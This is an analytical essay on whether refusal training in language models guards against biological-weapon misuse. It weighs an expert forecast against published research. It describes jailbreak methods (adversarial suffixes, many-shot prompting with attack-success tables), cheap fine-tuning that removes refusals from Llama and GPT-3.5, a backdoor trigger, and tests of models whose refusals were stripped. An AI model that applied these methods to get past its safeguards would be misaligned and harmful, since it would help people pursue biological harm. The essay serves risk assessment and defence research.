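# What jailbreak and fine-tuning research shows about refusal training as a safeguard against biological misuse

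## The forecast that safeguards can offset AI's added pandemic risk

Refusal training teaches an AI model to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. The leading developers of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) all use it. In experiments published since 2023, researchers have bypassed it with specially written prompts or removed its effects by training the model further.

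Those experiments bear on a 2025 forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and practised forecasters. Specialists in biology and biosecurity expected AI to raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic several times over, and expected a package of safeguards to cancel most of the rise. The package includes protection against jailbreaks. If that protection is weak, the forecast may be too hopeful, though that depends on exactly what the experts predicted.

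### Refusal training and the ways past it

A language model first learns from a very large body of text and retains much of the biology in it. Refusal training comes afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the two standard methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of the behaviour they want, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose which of several answers they prefer, and developers use those preferences as the reward signal for further training.

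Both methods change behaviour but leave the underlying knowledge in the model, so the forum classes refusal training as "behavioral alignment", separate from methods that limit capability, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training text. A model that declines a question about a dangerous pathogen may still hold information it could use to answer in its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts.

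A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks work for a single question, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests to the same model, which makes it far more useful to someone whose project involves many questions. Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under that attack. This rate does not measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without one. A jailbroken model can answer every test request and still give a novice little help in the laboratory.

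Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it for ordinary purposes, such as adapting a model to legal or medical work. But models learn refusals through training, and more training can undo them. Who can do this depends on how the developer releases the model. Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's own service, although some developers sell fine-tuning as part of that service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run the model and retrain it.

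Unlike refusal training, a classifier safeguard is a separate system that screens a model's inputs and outputs and can block them. It typically estimates the probability that a piece of text is harmful and blocks text that scores above a threshold the developer sets. If a prompt gets the model to stop refusing, the classifier can still block the prompt or the response. The weaknesses the Frontier Model Forum lists include that classifiers can miss a harmful request whose parts look innocent one at a time, block legitimate science, and slow the service down.

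Most large developers now use layered safeguards, which combine refusal training with classifiers, account monitoring and fixes for known jailbreaks. How much each layer adds depends on whether the layers fail independently. If an attack gets past the refusals one time in ten and past the classifier one time in ten, and these failures are independent, it gets past both one time in a hundred. If attacks that defeat one layer tend to defeat the other as well, the second layer adds much less.

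Open-weight models lose most of these layers. The essay *Tamper Resistance Is a Moving Target We Might Not Hit* explains that a safeguard on such a model has to be in the weights themselves, because anyone who has the weights can run them without the developer's surrounding software. A user who does so bypasses external classifiers and the developer's account monitoring.

### What the experts forecast

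In July 2025, FRI researchers published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters, often called superforecasters. They invited the forecasters because of their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts included faculty from highly ranked molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Most of the 46 held a doctorate, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

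Every respondent estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They then revised their estimates under thirteen scenarios for what AI could do and under different assumptions about which safeguards were in place. The most often quoted medians come from two separate sets of questions.

| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
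| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 1 in 330 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1 in 67 |
| AI lets half of non-experts synthesize influenza virus | 1.25% | 1 in 80 |
| The same influenza scenario, with the safeguard package | 0.4% | 1 in 250 |

The 0.4% forecast belongs to the influenza scenario, while the 1.5% forecast assumes only that AI equals virologists on a test. The published medians don't show how far the median expert thought safeguards would lower the 1.5%. The study's abstract can suggest that safeguards cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%, because it gives those two figures and leaves out the 1.25%. TIME, which had the results first, did the same in its article.

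The difference matters because a written test can check the troubleshooting assumption but not the influenza one. The troubleshooting test was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about experiments that have gone wrong. Most respondents expected AI to match the top team only after 2030, but when FRI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The influenza assumption concerns what ordinary people can make with AI's help. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later FRI survey of a different group by Parry, Williams and colleagues, recorded a small fall in median risk, from 0.3% to 0.2%, after a laboratory trial found no significant uplift for novices.

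The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the announcement of the study, gives the fullest wording of the safeguards. Respondents were to suppose that frontier models, the most capable of their time, had to be closed, that safeguards against jailbreaking were in place, and that major economies legally required companies that make synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA built to order) to screen both their customers and their orders. Together, these conditions are the FRI safeguard assumption. Short summaries tend to omit one of them. The announcement's own list of key findings, for example, mentions the jailbreak measures and the screening but omits the closed models.

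FRI's public summary gives only the combined effect of this package. It has no separate figures for closed models with jailbreak protection or for DNA screening, so it doesn't show how much of the fall the experts attributed to the AI safeguards. It also doesn't explain the reasoning behind the numbers. TIME reported that researchers, in interviews, welcomed efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their models from answering weapons-related prompts, but this approval is not an estimate of how much those efforts reduce risk. In a version of the question where AI enabled only 10% of non-experts to make influenza, the median forecast again returned close to the baseline with both kinds of measure in force.

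### If the safeguards worked only in part

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk (1.25 minus 0.3). The package of safeguards removes 0.85 of those points (1.25 minus 0.4), or about 89% of the added risk.

Now suppose that the package failed completely for a share *f* of would-be attackers and worked as the median expert expected for the rest. The annual risk would be a weighted average of the two figures, (1 − *f*) × 0.4 + *f* × 1.25, which simplifies to roughly

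0.4 + 0.85*f* percent.

If one attacker in ten got past the safeguards, risk would be about 0.49%. If half did, it would be about 0.83%, and the safeguards would offset about 45% of AI's added risk instead of 89%. These numbers are illustrative and are not an FRI result.

The formula overstates the risk from jailbreaks alone because it treats an attacker who gets past the model's safeguards as having got past DNA screening too. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls synthetic DNA the "highest-leverage chokepoint" on the way to a biological threat, because almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic nucleic acids. Suppose screening by itself would deliver half of the 0.85-point reduction. Then even if every attacker jailbroke the model, risk would be about 0.83% rather than the full 1.25%.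 The half is an invented figure, since the public summary doesn't give the real split.

The formula could understate the risk because it spreads danger evenly over attackers. Those who can defeat a safeguard may also be more skilled and persistent, and so account for more than their share of the risk. The formula could also overstate the risk, because the 0.4% probably already includes some safeguard failure. The experts were asked to assume that companies had anti-jailbreak measures in place, and a sensible respondent would not have assumed that those measures never fail. So *f* is best understood as failure beyond what the experts had already allowed for, and we don't know how much they allowed for.

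The 89% figure describes the gap between two group medians, so it need not be any one expert's opinion. The difference between two medians can also differ from the median of the differences. Suppose three experts put the risk without safeguards at 0.2%, 1.0% and 4.0%, and the risk with safeguards at 0.1%, 0.9% and 0.2% respectively. The median falls by 0.8 percentage points, from 1.0% to 0.2%, yet two of the three experts expected a cut of only 0.1 points. Nothing suggests that FRI's respondents gave answers as unusual as these.

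### Two ways to doubt the forecast

The experts estimated that the risk in 2028 would be 0.4% if AI had a certain capability and certain measures were in place. A doubter could argue that the measures would reduce the risk by far less than the experts estimated, even if governments and companies adopted all of them, or that the measures will not exist.

Successful jailbreaks of well-defended closed models count against this forecast, as does evidence that screening would miss some threats. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicts that screening which compares orders with a list of known threats will probably fail to detect future agents made with AI. If that is right, screening is a weaker backup than it seems when a model's refusals fail. The Institute for Progress is more hopeful about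 gaps in coverage. It estimates that screening would meaningfully reduce risk once roughly 80% of commercial providers did it, provided that attackers could not tell which providers did not screen.

Doubts about the condition are easier to document. It requires frontier models to be closed, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that open models are improving rapidly and that anyone can adapt them in private, outside any regulatory regime. It also requires screening by law, but TIME reported in July 2025 that synthesis companies had no legal duty to screen the sequences customers sent them. Nearly a year later, a group of life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials was still calling for a mandate in an open letter, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A signatory, writing in The Scientist's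 *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, supported a California bill with similar aims but warned that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules.

Experiments on open-weight models mostly belong with these doubts about the condition, since the FRI safeguard assumption excludes open models at the frontier. But it doesn't exclude open models behind the frontier, and the frontier moves. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a given level of capability becomes cheaper to reach over time, so other developers may match today's protected models without adding any safeguards. Every frontier model in 2028 could be closed while an open model slightly behind was already good enough to help a novice make influenza. The assumption would then be met as worded, but the expected fall in risk might still not occur.

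Older evidence gives limited support to either kind of doubt, because FRI collected its forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025. By then the best-known papers on jailbreaks and on fine-tuning away refusals, from 2023 and 2024, had been public for months or years, so the experts could have taken them into account. It is plausible that some had never read a paper on attacking language models, since FRI chose them for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity. The same experts also misjudged by years how soon AI would match virologists on the troubleshooting test, but misjudging the speed of AI progress could have led them to underrate future defences just as well as future attacks.

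## Getting past refusals with prompts: adversarial suffixes and many-shot jailbreaking

Two papers that were already public when FRI ran its survey show how well a prompt alone can bypass refusal training. In July 2023, researchers published an automated method of searching for text that makes models comply with harmful requests. In April 2024, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described an attack that uses a very long prompt and requires no search. Neither study was designed to test biological safeguards, and the models in both are now several generations old.

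### An automated search for jailbreaks

Before 2023, finding a jailbreak took considerable human ingenuity, and attempts to automate the work had mostly failed. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether a computer could find jailbreaks reliably. Their program searched for an adversarial suffix, a string of text, often close to gibberish, that is added after an ordinary request and makes the model start its reply by agreeing. A model that starts this way tends to carry on, a weakness that research on fine-tuning has since helped to explain. The search needed open-weight models because it used a model's internal calculations to judge which changes to the text would help.

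The researchers built AdvBench, a set of test requests that includes 500 harmful instructions, most of them written by a language model without safety training. The themes include threats, misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime and dangerous or illegal advice, but not biology.

For each model, the team tuned one suffix on 25 instructions and found that it worked as a universal jailbreak, succeeding on most of 100 new instructions. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, complied with 98% of the new instructions, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, complied with 84%. The best earlier search method had reached 35% on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

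The researchers got a more surprising result when they tested suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model family, on closed commercial models, whose internals they could not see. An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was built on. The table shows the share of 388 harmful instructions that each closed model complied with.

| Closed model | Request alone | With at least one of several suffixes |
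|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

The right-hand column shows the attack's best results, because an instruction counted as a success if any of the suffixes worked. The best single short suffix reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4. The scoring for PaLM-2 was even more lenient, because the researchers checked eight replies to each prompt and needed only one to comply.

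Zou and colleagues suggest two reasons why success rates ranged from 2.1% to 86.6%. They point out that Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it was in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on image-recognition systems were already known to transfer well between a model and its copies. They also suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface was blocking some prompts before the model saw them. Adding a step that one of the researchers devised by hand got Claude 2 to comply in some cases where the suffix alone had failed. The success rates therefore can't be used to rank the developers' refusal training, but they do suggest that transfer depends heavily on how closely the two models are related.

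Later work suggested that transfer is less dependable. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) built new suffixes with the same method and tested them on 13 open models. The suffixes transferred inconsistently, and hardly at all to models trained for safety on preferences between answers, the approach behind most commercial chatbots. Suffixes from one size of Llama 2 did not even work reliably on another size. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. They drew no firm conclusion from the closed models, because OpenAI might have since patched them without saying so.

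Some of the disagreement comes from scoring. Zou and colleagues counted a success when the model made a "reasonable attempt" at the request, so a wrong or useless answer could count. Meade and colleagues describe the original scoring as a brittle check for particular phrases, and used a separate model to judge whether replies were harmful. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports much higher success rates when replies were judged by their opening words than when GPT-4o assessed their content. AdvBench was also less varied than its size suggests, with 25 of its instructions containing the word "bomb".

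### Filling the prompt with examples of compliance

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no further training. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next word on the list. This is called in-context learning, and it usually improves with more examples. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested whether enough examples of compliance with harmful requests could override refusal training.

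A many-shot jailbreaking prompt contained an invented conversation in which an assistant answered one harmful request after another, followed by the attacker's real request. The attack became practical because developers greatly enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's own summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the window grew from about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in early 2023 to a million or more for some models a year later. The basic form of the attack also required access through a developer's programming interface, because chat websites did not let users insert invented earlier exchanges.

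The researchers tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy. All five gave the undesirable answers almost every time once the prompt held enough examples, roughly 128. On openly harmful requests, Claude 2.0 went from almost complete refusal to frequent compliance:

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
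|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

None of these four categories is biological. The paper does discuss biological weapons, where an attacker would struggle to fill a prompt with examples of the knowledge he is trying to obtain. The researchers therefore tested prompts with examples from topics other than the one in the final request. The attack was usually weaker, but it still became more effective with more examples, provided they were varied.

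The nearest thing to a biological test was a repeat of the work on HarmBench, a public benchmark, by a separate part of the team. They used 200 of its requests in six categories, one of which combines chemical and biological weapons with drugs. With 128 examples in the prompt, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of all the requests, compared with 2% under the best earlier attack on it. That overall rate is only weak evidence about biological requests, and the researchers warn against treating a low rate in any one category as a sign of resistance, because some categories supplied few examples for the prompts.

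As in the suffix study, these figures measure compliance. For the main experiments, Claude 2.0 itself sorted replies into refusals and potentially harmful answers, and it matched human labels about 98% of the time. The researchers did not check whether the instructions in those answers would work. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, later addressed this indirectly by testing models on harmless biology questions. They found that adding an adversarial suffix barely reduced Claude models' accuracy, and they cite earlier research with a similar result for many-shot prompts. Defenders therefore cannot count on jailbroken models giving low-quality answers, though answering multiple-choice questions accurately is still far from succeeding in a laboratory.

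### The power law, and what a defence has to change

Anil and colleagues also measured how likely a model was to give a particular harmful reply, which let them detect progress by the attacker even while the model was still refusing nearly every time. They found a regular pattern, a power law:

*L*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−α) + *K*

Here *n* is the number of examples in the prompt. *L*(*n*) is the negative logarithm of the probability of the harmful reply, averaged over test requests, so a high value means the reply is unlikely. The constant *C* sets how resistant the model is at the start, the exponent α sets how fast that resistance falls as examples are added, and *K* is a floor that *L*(*n*) approaches. Each doubling of the number of examples shrinks the gap between *L*(*n*) and *K* by the same proportion.

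In an invented case with one request, *C* is 8, α is 0.5 and *K* is 0. With one example, *L* is 8, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.03%. With 16 examples, *L* is 2 and the probability is about 14%. With 64, *L* is 1 and the probability is about 37%.

Now suppose extra safety training doubles *C* to 16. With one example, the chance of the harmful reply falls to about one in nine million, and anyone testing the model with short prompts would think the problem was solved. But at 256 examples, *L* is again 1 and the probability is back at 37%. To offset the extra training, the attacker only needs four times as many examples. More generally, when *K* is zero, multiplying *C* by *k* multiplies the number of examples needed by *k*^(1/α).

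A defence that lowered the exponent would be far more effective. If α fell from 0.5 to 0.25 while *C* stayed at 8, the attacker would need 4,096 examples to reach the same point. If the exponent were zero, extra examples would not help the attacker.

Anil and colleagues found that safety training changed the constant *C* but had little effect on the exponent α. This was true of ordinary supervised training, reinforcement learning, and training models specifically to respond harmlessly to many-shot prompts. Anthropic concluded that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak". A delay can still be useful, because if α is 0.1, doubling *C* multiplies the number of examples needed by 1,024, which may not fit in the context window. The researchers accept that this might be enough for models with limited windows, but note that windows keep growing and that combining the attack with other jailbreaks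 reduces the number of examples needed.

The researchers had more success changing the prompt before the model processed it. In one test, on deception requests with 205 examples, adding warnings before and after the user's text cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Placing examples of refusals at the start only cut it to 54%. The 2% comes from one model and one category of harm, and the researchers left it to later work to measure how much the warnings would hurt ordinary use.

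The Anthropic paper's finding about the exponent may not apply to every kind of training, either. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 4,000 examples, including attacks followed by proper refusals. They also tested stripping out the markers that separate one speaker from another. Each measure flattened the curve, and in several tests the training removed the downward slope. On one set of harmful requests, they projected that the attack would start working again at about 256 examples, roughly four times what the model's window could hold. Panickssery also co-wrote the Anthropic paper, so this revision comes from the same line of research, though it was tested on a much smaller model.

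### What happened to the attacks

Both teams warned developers before publishing. Zou and colleagues shared early results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and expected the particular suffixes in their paper to stop working. Anthropic briefed other AI companies and said it had added some defences to its own systems.

The suffix method has since become much less effective against well-defended models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 19 attacks on the same 100 harmful requests, allowing the suffix method up to 15 tries at each. It succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 15% to GPT-4o, where repeating the plain request succeeded on 7%. On Claude Sonnet 4, the suffix method did slightly worse than the plain request, succeeding on 2% of requests compared with 5%.

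Evidence on whether suffixes transfer to somewhat newer models comes from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a document or web page to try to take control of an AI agent. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), suffixes built on a small open Qwen model worked about 25% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models. They worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results fit the 2023 suggestion that transfer works best between related models, although the tests did not measure refusals.

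No one appears to have published a rerun of the basic many-shot attack on the flagship models of late 2026. Zhu and colleagues studied 28 jailbreaks, including one with a many-shot pattern, and report that most of them do not defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. The 2024 version of the attack would therefore probably fail against Claude now. These results don't show whether it would fail against models that run without such classifiers.

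### A general weakness or two repaired faults

These attacks can reasonably be treated as specific faults that researchers found and developers fixed. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traced the suffix attack to one shallow mechanism inside the models, and a targeted repair at least halved the attack's success with little loss of usefulness. The warnings that cut many-shot success to 2% were also a narrow fix. On this view, security research on language models works much as it does for other software, and a success rate measured in 2023 applies only to the models and defenses of that time.

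Other attacks, including many-shot jailbreaking, suggest that the weakness is general. In Luo and Han's tests, the suffix method failed against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but the strongest of their 19 attacks succeeded on 98% and 60% of requests respectively, with up to 36 tries at each request. Anil and colleagues found that many-shot jailbreaking follows power laws similar to those for learning harmless tasks from examples, so the attack seems to exploit an ability that makes the models useful. It also needed fewer examples on larger models in the Claude 2.0 family, presumably because they learned faster from the prompt.

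Refusal training by itself seems unreliable, since closing one route around it has repeatedly left others open. It is less clear that every deployed model will stay easy to jailbreak. Testers for the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found many universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), automated attacks that adapted to the model's replies succeeded on 5.0% of test requests to Fable 5 and 8.5% to Opus 4.8. Low rates like these also don't prove that refusals themselves have become robust, because when a prompt fails against a commercial service, an outside tester often can't tell whether the model refused or another safeguard blocked it.

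## Removing refusals by fine-tuning: Qi et al., BadLlama and open-weight models

Anyone who can fine-tune a model to remove its refusals doesn't need jailbreaks, because the model will then answer plain requests. In October 2023, two research teams showed that this could be done cheaply. One used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service for a closed model, and the other retrained open-weight models on a rented computer.

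### Ten examples for twenty cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune without seeing its parameters, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, the smallest of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 chat models. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. The instructions covered 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that scored 5.

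| Fine-tuning examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful ones | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful ones | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 with no harmful content, written to instil obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because the team used a different system prompt with each dataset. The obedience row shows the highest rate measured across several training lengths.

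The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples to train a model for safety. The last two rows show that a company fine-tuning a model only to make it more useful would also have weakened its refusals, though much less than an attacker would. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may partly erase the model's safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for caution.

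OpenAI checked customers' training data but flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. A stricter check was possible, since GPT-4 classified all 100 as harmful when the researchers tested it as a judge. Neither GPT-4 nor any other tool the team tried flagged the obedience examples. Mixing 100 examples of proper refusals into the harmful set cut the harmful-answer rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behaviour. The team made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of the test instructions, but to 63.3% when a secret trigger accompanied them.

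These figures describe OpenAI's service in 2023, and the team reported its findings to the company before publishing. A developer that hosts a fine-tuned model can also screen its answers or shut it down, but can't do either to a copy running on weights that someone has downloaded.

### The BadLlama papers

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics processor (GPU) and less than $200. Their version refused 5 of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, about 1%. On a second set of 783 prompts, which they wrote with GPT-4's help, Meta's original refused 95% and their version refused 0.6%.

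The new model was no less able than the old one. Scores rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. A method that removed refusals by damaging the model would be of little use to an attacker. The team kept its model and training data private.

A year later the price had fallen again. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), also from Palisade, removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes on one GPU for under $2.50. The 8-billion-parameter version took five minutes and cost less than $0.50. Newer techniques were three to five times faster, and one of them needed no training. In the first paper in the series, removing the refusals from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had taken tens of hours of computing.

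The drop from $200 to $2.50 exaggerates the progress somewhat. The earlier figure included the cost of generating training examples, while Volkov reused examples that his colleagues already had. His main measure, the attack success rate, counts attempts to answer, so, as he notes, a model could score well while producing gibberish. His models did about as well as the originals on standard exam-style tests, which makes gibberish unlikely, but he left measuring answer quality properly to later work.

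Most attackers would not have to pay even $2.50. Volkov points out that one person can remove the refusals and share the result as a file of under 100 megabytes, which others can add to their own copy of the model. He found that a good public version of Llama 3 70B without refusals appeared 20 days after Meta released the model.

### Why so little training is enough

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), by several of the researchers behind the GPT-3.5 experiment, found that safety training mostly changes the model's choice of the first few tokens. On harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. A reply that begins this way tends to stay harmless, because text that follows a refusal rarely goes on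 to give the help.

Models without any safety training behave the same way. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests. When the researchers began its replies with an apology and the start of a refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore look very successful even if it teaches a model little more than to open its replies with a refusal.

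To see whether this had happened, the researchers compared the safety-trained and base versions at each position in a harmful answer. They used a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*(*v*) × log(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to *v* as the next token, *q*(*v*) is the base model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the safety-trained model gives the refusal 99% and the base model gives it 10%, *D* is about 2.2. If the two models assign the same probabilities, *D* is zero. In the real models, *D* was large over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller after that, so the safety-trained model's later predictions were much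 the same as those of the base model, which had not been trained to refuse.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly undid what safety training had changed, mainly the opening tokens of the model's responses. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two parameter updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Six updates could hardly have taught the model 11 categories of harmful knowledge. It must already have had that knowledge, and fine-tuning removed the tendency to refuse that had kept the model from using it.

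The adversarial suffixes of 2023 exploited the same weakness through the prompt, by getting the model to begin its reply with agreement. The 2024 paper found that training on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals made models more robust to several prompt-based attacks. It also found that refusals lasted longer when fine-tuning limited how much the opening tokens could change. A company that runs fine-tuning as a service could impose that limit on its customers, but someone with downloaded weights can leave it out. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending models in longer conversations, still describes safety alignment in current models as "known to be shallow".

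### What removed refusals would give a bioterrorist

None of these experiments tested whether a model without refusals would help someone make a biological weapon. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) came closer. At an event at MIT, 17 people with varying knowledge of biology pretended to be bioterrorists trying to obtain a historical pandemic virus. Each questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the original and one without refusals, and could also search the web.

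The researchers told participants to state their malicious purpose openly. The original model almost always refused these requests, so it could stand in for a future model with perfect safeguards. The altered version nearly always tried to help. Within one to three hours, several participants had learned that the project would be feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills. Nobody obtained all the information they needed, although one participant came very close. All but one found the altered model much more helpful than the original.

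Removing the refusals cost about $200, while the researchers estimated that renting the computers to train such a model from scratch would cost $3 million to $6 million. They concluded that releasing the weights of a sufficiently capable model would spread dangerous abilities no matter how good its safeguards were. They proposed holding developers who release weights liable for resulting catastrophes and requiring them to insure against that liability.

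The study compared a model that refused with one that didn't, so it can show what the refusals held back. It can't show uplift, because no group worked with the internet alone, and participants might have found just as much with a search engine. Participants also lost considerable time to references and facts that the models invented. Gopal and colleagues reply that they never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. They argue that a model which explains and organises it makes a project easier for a non-expert, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. That is plausible, but measuring the size of the effect would require a comparison group with only the internet.

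Despite this objection, the experiments on Llama 2 and Llama 3 support the claim that releasing a capable model's weights makes its refusals nearly worthless against a determined user. The results from the 17 participants could not establish whether Llama 2 was capable enough for this to matter, and it probably wasn't. In a 2024 revision of their paper, Lermen and colleagues cited studies by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND to support the view that the models of that time posed only limited misuse risks.

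### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first large open-weight language model in years. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the larger version as dangerous as possible before the release. Earlier developers had usually reported how often the released model refused, but OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the refusals and tested what the model could then do.

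Its researchers simulated an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They reduced refusals to nearly zero, then trained the model further on biology and let it browse the web. The released model had scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. The retrained model beat the approximate expert score of 20% on that set, but was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

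OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had placed below its "High" threshold for biology, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and lower on the other three. On four tests by SecureBio, FRI's partner in the virology comparison, the two models performed about equally overall. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold even after this training.

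This is better evidence about biological risk than a refusal rate, although it comes from a company deciding whether to release its own product. But "no better than o3" was less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 had already matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, as FRI's 1.5% forecast assumed AI would. That test was also one of SecureBio's four tests. So by August 2025, an open model performed about as well across a group of tests as the closed model that had met the experts' assumption about troubleshooting.

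The finding was also limited to one model at one time. Wallace and colleagues argued that gpt-oss added little to what other open models could already do, but they warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out. They expected even small open models might eventually cross the High threshold.

Open models have since improved a great deal. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, put the usual gap between open and closed models at six to twelve months. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating a closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology as a precaution. If the usual gap held, open models would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026. This extrapolation is rough, but it fits what has happened in cybersecurity. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)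 found the gap there shrank in 2026.

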